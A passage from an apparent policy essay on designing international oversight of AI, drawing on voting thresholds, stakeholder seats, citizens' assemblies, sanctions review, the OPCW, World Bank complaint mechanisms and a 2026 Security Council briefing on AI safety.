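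The right number of keys also depends on whether they start or stop a model. If seven of nine holders must agree to start it, any three can keep it switched off, which may be expensive but leaves time to persuade or replace them. If seven must agree to stop it, any three can keep it running. A body might therefore require seven keys to start a dangerous system and only three to stop it. The chance of three corrupt holders is 5.3 per cent in the table, so holders might well abuse the power to stop a model, perhaps to hurt a competitor. The other six could not restart it by themselves, so the owner would lose money until one of the three relented or the body replaced them.

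## Giving workers, firms, citizens and parliaments a say

Governments would probably choose the keyholders of an AI system under a treaty, as they choose the delegates to most international bodies. People outside government can take part in three ways. They can have a hearing, which lets them speak or submit papers that the body's members are free to ignore, a vote that counts towards the decision, or a veto, which means the decision fails without their consent. The UN's first advisory body on AI, which Secretary-General Guterres created for one year in 2023, gave its members only a hearing, since no government had to follow their advice. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

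In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014), Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues recorded the formal access that 298 organs of 50 international organisations gave to campaign groups, companies and foundations between 1950 and 2010. Access became much more common overall and grew in every region and subject they studied. Organisations opened up most where they needed the groups' resources and where more of their members were democracies, and least where governments were guarding their sovereignty. A general belief in participation mattered less than earlier research had suggested. If AI bodies follow the same pattern, developers will gain access easily because the bodies will need their expertise.

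### Four bodies that share decisions

A few organisations go further and give people outside national governments a vote or a veto.

| Body | Who takes part besides governments | A power they have | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Employers and workers from each country | Vote on labour treaties | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Global Fund | Companies, foundations, charities and people affected by the diseases | Vote on funding and leadership | Two-thirds of each of two groups |
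| ICANN | Internet businesses, technical bodies and individual users | Reject the budget or remove the whole board | Four of five groups, one of which represents governments |
| European Parliament | Members whom voters elect | Accept or reject a new European Commission | A majority of the votes cast |

#### Employers and workers at the ILO

Each ILO member country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can oppose their own government. If everyone votes, employers cast a quarter of the votes, which is too few to block a treaty unless just over a sixth of the government delegates join them.

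In 2005 employers blocked a treaty on work in fishing when most of them abstained. The count was 288 in favour and 8 against, and because abstentions do not count towards the quorum of 297, the treaty failed by one vote. The conference adopted a revised version in 2007 by 437 votes to 2. Employers' voting rights therefore worked as a check, though fishing crews had to wait two more years for the treaty.

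Employers also help choose which governments the conference questions about serious breaches of labour treaties. In 2012 they disputed the view that one of these treaties protects the right to strike. Because of this dispute, employers and workers could not agree on a list of countries, and the responsible committee questioned no governments about such breaches that year.

#### Two groups at the Global Fund

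The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. One group has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The other has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations and one for people living with the diseases. When the board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs two-thirds of each group, which means seven votes out of ten if everyone is present. Any four members of either group can therefore block it, so the three members who represent non-governmental organisations and patients can block a motion with the support of one developing-country member.

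The board used this rule when it looked for a new executive director in 2006. At a meeting in Guatemala, no candidate won enough votes in both groups, so the board reopened the search and chose Michel Kazatchkine in February 2007. The rule prevented donors and recipients from imposing a director on each other, but it made the search several months longer.

#### ICANN after 2016

Until 2016 ICANN ran the internet's central directory under a contract with the US government. When the contract ended, ICANN had no outside supervisor, so its new rules gave power to five groups, together called the Empowered Community. The groups represent the regional address registries, the managers of country domains such as .fr, the businesses and others concerned with general domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. They can reject budgets and strategic plans, remove directors and refuse changes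 to the most important bylaws.

They first used these powers in 2017, when they approved, without changes, the board's plan to move complaints about its own decisions to a new committee. The vote tested the procedure but did not restrain the board. A dispute over money or a director's job would be a much harder test than this agreed change.

#### The European Parliament and the Commission

National governments nominate the members of the European Commission. The European Parliament then questions the nominees and votes on the whole team. It has no formal vote on individual nominees, but it can threaten to reject the whole team over one of them.

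In 2004 many members of the European Parliament objected to Rocco Buttiglione, Italy's nominee for justice commissioner, who had said at his hearing that he might think homosexuality a sin. José Manuel Barroso, the incoming president of the Commission, expected to lose the vote on his team and withdrew it on the day of the vote. Italy and Latvia replaced their nominees, another nominee moved to a different portfolio, and the Parliament approved the new team in November. The Parliament had checked the governments that chose the nominees as well as the Commission. Five years earlier, its threat to dismiss the Santer Commission had helped force that Commission to resign.

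### Assemblies chosen by lot

Outsiders have a say in these four bodies through an election or an organisation. A lottery can also bring in people who would never stand for office or join a campaign.

The Global Assembly of 2021 was a citizens' assembly for the whole world. A computer picked 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a better chance. Local organisations near each place recruited a handful of possible members, and a second lottery chose 100 people from them to match the world's population by sex, age, region, education and attitude to climate change. The members came from 49 countries and met online for 68 hours, with interpreters and local hosts to help those who spoke no English or had no computer.

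The organisers asked them how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Their declaration called for the severe destruction of nature to become a crime, and for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include a right to a healthy environment. They presented an early version in November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but went on meeting until December, after the conference had ended. The conference had no duty to reply, and its main agreement does not mention the assembly.

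Ireland's experience suggests that linking a citizens' assembly to a decision matters more than choosing its members by lottery. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens, which could only advise, recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament had committed to considering the recommendations, and a parliamentary committee took them up. In 2018, 66 per cent of voters approved the change.

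Deliberation on AI has so far been closer to the Global Assembly. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. They could only advise. A year earlier Meta commissioned a discussion among more than 1,500 people in four countries about how chatbots should behave. The company chose the subject and was free to use or ignore the answers.

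#### How well a lottery resists capture

Suppose 1 per cent of adults belong to a movement that wants to dominate an assembly of 100. If a lottery fills the seats from all adults and everyone chosen accepts, the movement would get one seat on average, and its chance of getting ten or more would be about 1 in 13 million.

But people can decline to serve. If every member of the movement accepts an invitation and only 5 per cent of other people do, the movement makes up 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent, of those willing to serve, and a lottery among them would give it about 17 of the 100 seats. Organisers can correct for this only if they ask people about whatever distinguishes the movement's members, because quotas for age or education would not reveal that it is overrepresented. The organisers also choose the question and the experts, and influencing the result that way may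 be easier than getting people into seats.

### What the public wants

In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) tested whether people want more say in international bodies. They showed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States descriptions of hypothetical versions of the UN that differed at random in nine features, such as whether decisions were binding and who chose the representatives. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed support.

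The survey found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for moving decisions to organs that represent citizens more directly. People's preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more influence. An elected assembly for an AI authority might therefore be popular overall but lose support in countries where people realise they would have few seats. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to choose a design, whereas they might have to if they obeyed a real body's decisions.

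### Do organised interests fill the seats?

Opening a body to outsiders might give more power to groups that already have plenty. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit a billion people by $10 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lose. But each company would pay a team to attend every meeting to avoid its loss, while hardly anyone would attend to gain $10.

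Reserved seats prevent companies from taking the workers' places, but somebody still has to decide who speaks for the workers. ILO member governments must choose delegates in agreement with their country's most representative organisations. In 1921 the Dutch government picked a worker delegate whom several smaller union federations supported, and the largest federation objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice upheld the choice because the smaller federations together had more members. Where a country has only one legal union federation and the ruling party controls it, as in China, the worker delegate's vote is in practice a third vote for the government. The ILO estimates that about three-fifths of the world's workers have informal jobs, and few of them belong to a union.

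The four bodies therefore spread power among organised groups more reliably than among people in general. This is still worth having, because an employer and a union leader who both have votes can stop each other, even if neither represents street vendors.

#### Four speakers at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Before the members spoke, they heard from Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN's panel on AI, and the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

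The state that holds the Council's presidency, which changes every month, has a large say in who gets to speak. At the AI debate of September 2025, the president proposed inviting the participants, and the proposal passed because nobody objected (United Nations, 2025). The expected speakers were Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For a December 2024 meeting under the American presidency, a United Nations notice listed Guterres and at least one representative of civil society. France, which presided in September 2026, gave three of the four places to companies.

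In an IPS Journal opinion piece, a former chief of staff of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, objects that apart from Council members' own representatives, the briefing's speakers included no women and no one from civil society or the Global South. France could have invited the scientific panel's other co-chair, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The former official also complains that the briefing left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality, but partly blames the Council's mandate, which covers only peace and security. A union leader might have raised those subjects, but the Council could have done little about them.

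Chinese companies were missing too. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the four speakers, although a source had told Reuters before the meeting that both had been invited to make statements, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Delangue told the Council his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

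The executives used their places to support some regulation. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Delangue suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do, and called for more use of open-source AI, which would also suit Hugging Face's business of hosting open models.

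*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed. He also rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race, which he said was the product of their own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. One independent speaker could therefore contradict the companies on the point that mattered most to them. Executives are unlikely to ask for everything that campaigners want. Outside the chamber, Aguirre (2026) also called for licensing in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, and for executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm.

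None of the four had a vote, and RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced no agreement. The US representative, Michael Kratsios, restated his government's objection to global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, but nobody at the meeting gave anyone else a share in those decisions.

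The following day Trump received Xi in Washington. The two presidents later had dinner at the White House with technology executives including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Keeping such companies out of a UN meeting would hardly reduce their influence, because their executives can reach presidents directly. A formal seat would help a union of data workers in Nairobi far more than it would help OpenAI, because the union has no such access.

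## Separating functions and reviewing decisions

A seat or a vote lets people influence a decision before a body makes it, but someone whose bank account the body has already frozen needs a reviewer who had no part in the decision and can overturn it. This review matters most when a single organ wrote the rule, gathered the facts and judged the breach.

### Why these jobs belong apart

If one body both writes a rule and judges cases under it, its officials can interpret the rule broadly to catch someone they dislike or narrowly to spare a friend. Combining investigation and judgment causes a subtler problem, because officials who have spent a year building a case find it hard to see its flaws, even if they are honest.

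The body that writes the rules may also have helped cause the harm being investigated. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, was part of the Department of Transportation until Congress made it independent in 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and approves aircraft, is part of the same department. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the board criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the FAA had accepted when it approved the plane. The board might have found it harder to criticise the FAA if it had still answered to the department.

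Some bodies both investigate and judge cases, and rely on courts to correct their mistakes. The European Commission investigates companies for breaking competition law, accuses them and fines them. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in October 2024. The courts corrected the decision, but this took 15 years, and few companies could go without a billion euros for that long. If someone other than the investigators had judged the case at the start, Intel might not have needed the courts.

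### A challenge inspection, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and divides responsibility for the ban among several bodies. States wrote the rules in the treaty. Inspectors from the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, find the facts, and the organisation's Executive Council of 41 member states judges whether anyone broke the rules.

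Most inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared. A challenge inspection is for a site that a government may be hiding. Suppose state A suspects that state B is making nerve agent at a pesticide plant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* and the annex on verification, the inspection would go like this:

1. **Request.** A sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, but does not judge whether the suspicion is justified.
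2. **A chance to stop it.** The Council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all its members agree. Neither A nor B may take part in the vote. Preparations continue in the meantime.
3. **Entry.** B gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It may cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. A may send an observer if B agrees.
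4. **Report.** The inspectors report what they found and how far B cooperated. The report goes to every member of the OPCW.
5. **Judgment.** The Council decides whether B broke the treaty and whether A abused its right to ask. If A did, the Council considers making it pay some of the cost. For the most serious penalties, such as suspending B's rights, the Council makes a recommendation to the conference of all members.

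The inspectors therefore cannot punish B, and the Council cannot write the findings. B must let the team in, but A cannot prolong an inspection that finds nothing.

#### What the default does

The 12-hour rule favours A because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council acts. A treaty that required the Council's approval would favour B. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, requires such approval through a vote of its executive council before an inspection can happen.

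| Rule | Votes needed | Who gains from an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: cancel a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 against it | The state that wants the inspection |
| Chemical weapons: the Council's usual rule for important decisions | 28 of 41 in favour | The state that wants nothing to happen |
| Nuclear test ban: approve an inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | The state under suspicion |

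Suppose 20 members of the OPCW's Council want the inspection, 12 oppose it and 9 abstain to avoid offending either side. Under Article IX the inspection goes ahead, because opponents need 31 votes to block it. If the Council had to approve it under its usual rule, it would fail, because approval would take 28 votes. Diplomats abstain for many reasons unrelated to the case, such as a trade deal or a lack of instructions from their capital, and the default outcome determines which side their abstentions help.

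B regains the advantage when the Council judges the report. A finding against B is an important decision and needs 28 votes, so 14 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. But they cannot suppress the report, which every government will have read.

#### An untested procedure

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force, although the OPCW has rehearsed such inspections and the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the treaty.

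Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. A request may reveal what their spies know. The accused state could move the evidence before the inspectors get inside, and a clean report would then help it and embarrass the accuser. It might also request an inspection in return. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used a milder procedure under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to reply and answered with questions of its own, and no state requested an inspection.

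There is no known case of anyone withdrawing a plan or abandoning a factory because of the threat of a challenge inspection, though the threat may have deterred someone. The procedure is well designed on paper, but it does not yet count as a working check.

The OPCW's work in Syria tested the separation of fact-finding from judgment. The OPCW can send investigators in under 24 hours when someone reports the use of chemical weapons, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), which describes these investigations as non-judicial. In April 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. That July the Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to act on the finding. HSToday reports that it demanded that Syria stop using chemical weapons and cooperate with the investigators. Syria did not comply,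 and in April 2021 the conference of all members suspended its voting rights.

Because the investigators had no vote and the Council had not investigated, Russia and Syria could not easily dismiss the finding as a majority's opinion, although they rejected it. But the penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks.

### People on a sanctions list

The Security Council's list of terrorism suspects did not separate these jobs. In 1999 the Council ordered sanctions against the Taliban, and it soon extended them to people and groups linked to Al-Qaida. Every country had to freeze the money of those listed and, later, refuse them entry. The Council made these rules, and a committee of the same 15 states decided by consensus whom to list, often relying on one government's intelligence. The committee held no hearings. Someone who wanted to get off the list had to persuade their own government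 to ask, and any one of the 15 members could then refuse.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He asked the EU's courts to annul the freeze. A lower court dismissed his case in 2005, holding that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision.

In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It said it was reviewing only the EU's own regulation, and that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out the Council's orders. Kadi had never learned the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not review the case. The Court annulled the freeze as far as it concerned him, but let it stand for three months so the EU could correct the procedure.

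The Commission sent Kadi a summary of reasons from the UN committee, read his reply and froze his assets again that November. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeals in July 2013. The Court held that the authorities must prove at least one reason for a listing. It found most of the allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had given the judges evidence for any of them. This was partly because the Commission had only the committee's summary, and the governments holding any underlying evidence did not share it.

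#### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council could ignore these European judgments, but its sanctions would not work well if the EU did not enforce them. In resolution 1904, of December 2009, the Council noted legal challenges to its sanctions and created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer to whom people on the list can apply directly. The Kadi case was probably not the only cause, since campaigners and several governments had also been asking for fairer procedures.

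The Ombudsperson first spends four to six months collecting information from governments, then two to four months questioning the petitioner, usually in person, and writing a report. The Ombudsperson then recommends either keeping the petitioner on the list or removing them.

At first the committee still needed consensus to remove anyone. In June 2011 the Security Council replaced this with reverse consensus. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it. A member can instead refer the case to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, but no member is known to have done so.

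To estimate roughly how much the change matters, suppose each of the 15 members independently has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to keep a name on the list. The old rule removed the name only if all 15 wanted it removed, which has a one in a quadrillion chance of happening. Reverse consensus removes the name unless all 15 want to keep it. The chance that they all do is 0.9¹⁵, or 21 per cent, so the petitioner comes off the list 79 per cent of the time, even though nearly every member would prefer otherwise. The effect is smaller in practice because real members influence one another, and an angry one could refer the case to the Council.

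Recent cases show how the default works. The committee heard the report on Lionel Dumont on 23 December 2024 and removed his name 60 days later. Yassine Chekkouri waited 63 days for his removal in 2024. But in three other recent cases, where the Ombudsperson's report led to a refusal, the committee decided the same day.

Trade disputes show the same effect. Before 1995, every country in the trading system, including the loser, had to accept a panel's ruling before it took effect. Panels ruled against Europe's restrictions on banana imports in 1993 and 1994, and Europe blocked both rulings. The WTO then adopted reverse consensus, so the loser could block a ruling only if the winner also agreed to reject it. In 1997 Europe lost again over bananas and could not block the ruling. Even so, Europe took years to change its import rules, and did so only after the United States imposed retaliatory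 tariffs.

#### Petitions and removals

By 28 March 2025 the Office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had completed the process, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had granted 72, removing 67 people and 28 organisations from the list, and refused 33. At least one more name came off the list that June, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

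The success rate of petitions has fallen. By August 2018 the committee had granted 57 of 74 petitions, or 77 per cent, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018). It granted 15 of the next 31, just under half. People with the strongest cases may have applied first, and the Office also gets repeat requests from people it has already turned down. Either would lower the rate without any change in how the Ombudsperson judges cases.

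Kadi was one of those who succeeded. The committee removed him from its sanctions list in October 2012, nine months before his final victory in court. The Ombudsperson could do more for him than the judges, who could free only his assets in Europe.

#### Limits of the office

The Ombudsperson asks whether there are good enough reasons for a listing today and does not review the original decision, so nobody tells the petitioner whether the committee was wrong to list him. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) acknowledges that petitioners have no due process when the committee lists them. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that the procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection.

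Access to evidence has improved but depends on governments' goodwill. The Ombudsperson's Office has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments about classified information. In two cases that finished in 2024, seven governments did not reply to its requests. Since 2024, petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's report with the sensitive parts removed, instead of only a summary.

The reviewer's own position is weak too. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on the budget. In one recent case, Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and a character witness because the UN had no money for his flight. The committee gave him two more months, and he travelled when the money arrived. Malanjum resigned in March 2025, with effect from October, and gave no reason in his report to the Council. The Office's mandate runs until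 June 2027, as Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes, and the Council could decline to renew it.

The Office serves only people on the Al-Qaida and ISIL list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can send requests to the UN Focal Point for De-listing, where no comparable default applies.

In 2026 a dispute over Iran kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its committees. The Al-Qaida committee had no chair in February, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026). By August the delay was the longest in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). A rule that removes a name when members fail to agree gives petitioners some protection from such disputes, but the 60-day period begins only after the committee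 has considered the report.

### Complaints against the World Bank

Before the 1990s, people who lost their homes to a World Bank project had nobody at the Bank to complain to except the officials who had approved it. In 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment when it financed the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. Campaigners took the findings to the US Congress, where members threatened to withhold money from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. In 1993 the Bank's Board, which represents its member governments, agreed to set up a three-person Inspection Panel independent of the Bank's managers, and the Panel opened in 1994.

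Two or more people who think a project has harmed them can ask the Panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel hears the managers' answer and visits the area. If the Board approves an investigation, the Panel reports its findings to the Board. The Bank's managers then write an action plan, which the Board approves. The Panel cannot stop a project or award compensation.

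The managers whose mistakes the Panel has found therefore propose the remedy themselves. They also report on their own progress twice a year, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). The Panel publishes these reports, so outsiders can at least compare what the managers promised with what happens.

The Panel has nevertheless changed some decisions. Its first case concerned Arun III, a large dam in Nepal, and in 1995 the Bank's president withdrew support for the project. In 2000, after a critical Panel report on a plan to move about 58,000 farmers onto land where Tibetans and Mongolians lived, China withdrew its request for the Bank's money and said it would carry out the plan with its own. The Panel had stopped the Bank from taking part, but it had no power to stop China from going ahead.

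By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, 52 of them from Africa, according to Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Many complaints never lead to an investigation. By its 25th anniversary the Panel had received 128 complaints and was on its 36th investigation, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. In its 2025 financial year it processed only eight new requests and registered six, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*. People may not know that the Panel exists, or may fear retaliation if they complain. The Panel issued guidelines on responding to retaliation in 2016.

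The Bank is considering whether to merge the Panel with its other complaint offices. Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, legal academics who helped to establish the Panel, warn in the Inter Press Service article that a badly handled merger could make the system less independent. They want compliance reviews to stay with a panel of three, because managers could more easily pressure one person. Their reasoning is sound, though they are defending a body they helped to create.

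#### Fishermen against a lender

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, has its own complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal power station in Gujarat, India. Local people complained that the plant was ruining their fishing and polluting their water and air. In 2013 the CAO found that the IFC had not done enough to ensure the project met its environmental and social standards. Bradlow and Hunter cite this as a case in which the IFC ignored a finding against it.

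Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman, and several others sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based. The lower courts dismissed the case because they read a 1945 law as making international organisations almost completely immune from lawsuits. In February 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one in Jam v. IFC that the law gives these organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities.

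But people can sue a foreign government over commercial activity only if the case is sufficiently connected to the United States. The lower courts decided that this case was essentially about a power station in India, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022, so the fishermen got no money despite winning an important point of law. The ruling also doesn't apply to every international organisation. The UN, for example, has wider immunity under a separate treaty.

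More recently, the IFC has adopted 88 per cent of the CAO's compliance recommendations in its action plans, according to CAO (2025). Adopting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, so people in Gujarat cannot tell from this figure alone whether the next complaint would end differently.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, cannot hear cases against international organisations because only states can be parties to its cases. The UN's main organs and certain agencies can ask it for an advisory opinion, but the opinion does not bind them.

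An advisory opinion can still change a decision. The treaty that founded the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, created a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". In January 1959 the agency's assembly of members left Liberia and Panama off the committee, although they ranked third and eighth by the tonnage of ships on their registers. Traditional maritime powers argued that the ships belonged to foreigners, who registered them there to save on taxes and wages.

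The assembly asked the Court whether this election was lawful. In June 1960 the judges ruled, by nine votes to five, that it was not. They held that "ship-owning" meant registered tonnage and that the assembly could not choose another measure. In 1961 the assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included both countries.

The case was about as easy as such a review can be, because the assembly had asked the question itself, nobody disputed the tonnage figures, the treaty gave a number, and the losing states only had to share a committee. A check can also work without favouring the more deserving side. Many sailors would have preferred the traditional maritime powers to win, because the registers of Liberia and Panama had a poor reputation for safety and pay.

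#### Lockerbie

The Court did much less when the Security Council's authority was at stake. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyan intelligence agents and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya refused, relying on a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft that allows a country to try suspects itself instead of extraditing them. On 3 March 1992 it took both countries to the Court.

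Libya asked the judges for an urgent order to protect it from threats and sanctions while they considered the case. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later, before the judges had ruled, the Security Council, where both defendants were permanent members, ordered Libya to hand over the suspects or face sanctions.

On 14 April the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that Council decisions bind all UN members and that, under the UN Charter, obligations to the UN override other treaties. The judges said they were not giving a final view on whether the Council's resolution was lawful. In 1998 they ruled that the case could go ahead, but the parties dropped it in 2003 before a judgment. The Court has still not decided whether it may overrule the Council.

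The Court had good reasons for caution. It could not easily tell the Council, after only a few weeks, that a terrorist bombing was no threat to peace, and Libya was an unsympathetic party. A Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands later convicted one of the two suspects. But the timing was troubling, because while the judges were deliberating, two parties to the lawsuit had helped change the law that applied to it.

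Libya got some of what it wanted by other means. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the sanctions that September unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. In August both agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. Governments that refused to enforce the sanctions had put pressure on the Security Council, much as the European judges did ten years later, and this pressure probably helped bring about the agreement.

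### What the successful reviews have in common

| Review | Pressure on the body from outside | Evidence the reviewer had | Who wins if nobody acts on the review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadi | Courts could stop enforcement in the EU | Only a summary, and the judges held that against the authorities | The person on the list | Two annulments |
| UN Ombudsperson | European judgments | Government information, some of it classified | The petitioner, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal | At least 73 petitions granted |
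| Inspection Panel | Donors and publicity | The Bank's files and staff | The Bank | Some projects dropped |
| Jam | A US court | The case ended before a trial | The IFC | No compensation |
| Maritime committee | Little | Undisputed figures | The assembly | A new committee |
| Lockerbie | African states, late in the case | The case ended before judgment | The Security Council | No ruling on the Council's powers |

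The biggest successes combined an outside court that the body could not safely ignore, a reviewer who could obtain the evidence or penalise those who withheld it, and a default that favoured the person complaining. Six cases are too few to prove that all three are necessary. The maritime committee case had little outside pressure and no helpful default, but still succeeded because the members were willing to accept the answer. These features matter most when the body does not want to be corrected.

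Outside leverage was probably the most important of them, because it helped produce the others. The Council gave people on its list a reviewer and a default in their favour after European judges began to annul the measures that carried out its sanctions. The World Bank created its Panel after legislators threatened its funding. Neither acted simply because someone had pointed out that its procedures were unfair.

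However, a court with this leverage can disrupt sanctions against a guilty man as well as an innocent one, and the EU's judges have no special claim to speak for the rest of the world. If courts in China, the United States and Europe all reviewed the same body's orders, they might disagree. States can reduce that risk by giving the body a good reviewer of its own, since outside judges then have less reason to step in.

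A favourable default also moves power to the reviewer. Once the committee had to be unanimous to reject the Ombudsperson's advice, the Ombudsperson in effect decided who came off the list. A single government can no longer block a removal with its own vote in the committee, so it has more reason to care about who is appointed Ombudsperson, how long they serve and who pays for their travel.

### Urgent decisions

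People who want strong international bodies often object that review takes too long. A body that must stop a weapons shipment tonight cannot wait for a hearing, and someone whose assets are about to be frozen can empty an account in an afternoon. The Ombudsperson took nearly 14 months to get Dumont off the list, which is far too slow for an emergency.

But almost none of these reviews delayed the original decision. The European judges accepted that authorities may freeze money without warning, because a warning would defeat the purpose, as long as they give their reasons afterwards. Sanctions stay in force while the Ombudsperson investigates. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, preparations for an inspection continue while the Council decides whether to cancel it. In each case the body can act at once, and the review limits how long a mistake lasts.

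This answers the objection about urgency, but the harm from delay then falls on the person who has been wronged, such as Kadi, who spent 11 years on the list.

Courts can shorten the wait by making a quick first ruling and leaving the full case for later. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, does this when a country seizes a foreign ship. The tribunal's first case, in November 1997, was about an oil tanker that Guinea had detained. Three weeks after receiving it, the tribunal ordered Guinea to release the ship and crew in return for a financial guarantee of $400,000, which Guinea would hold as security while the dispute continued. Guinea took almost three months to release them, so even a fast court depends on someone willing to carry out its orders.

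A quick initial review suits some orders better than others. Judges can leave an order to pause a risky activity in force while they study it, because a mistaken pause mainly causes delay and financial loss, which the body can compensate. A later judgment cannot undo destruction, so the sensible rule is to let the body seal something off immediately but make it wait for a judge's ruling before destroying it.

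## Control by member states through appointments, money and withdrawal

Member governments have more control over an international organisation than a court that can make it undo one decision, because they choose the people who run it, pay its bills and may leave. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, argue that bodies such as the World Bank and the WTO are for this reason more accountable in many respects than powerful states. They think critics who call these bodies unaccountable really object to who holds the bodies accountable.

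In their sense of the word, a body is accountable if somebody has the right to judge it against a standard and punish it for falling short. Checks and balances require several parties to agree before anything happens, whereas accountability comes afterwards, though officials who expect punishment may behave better beforehand. Grant and Keohane find seven mechanisms at work in world politics:

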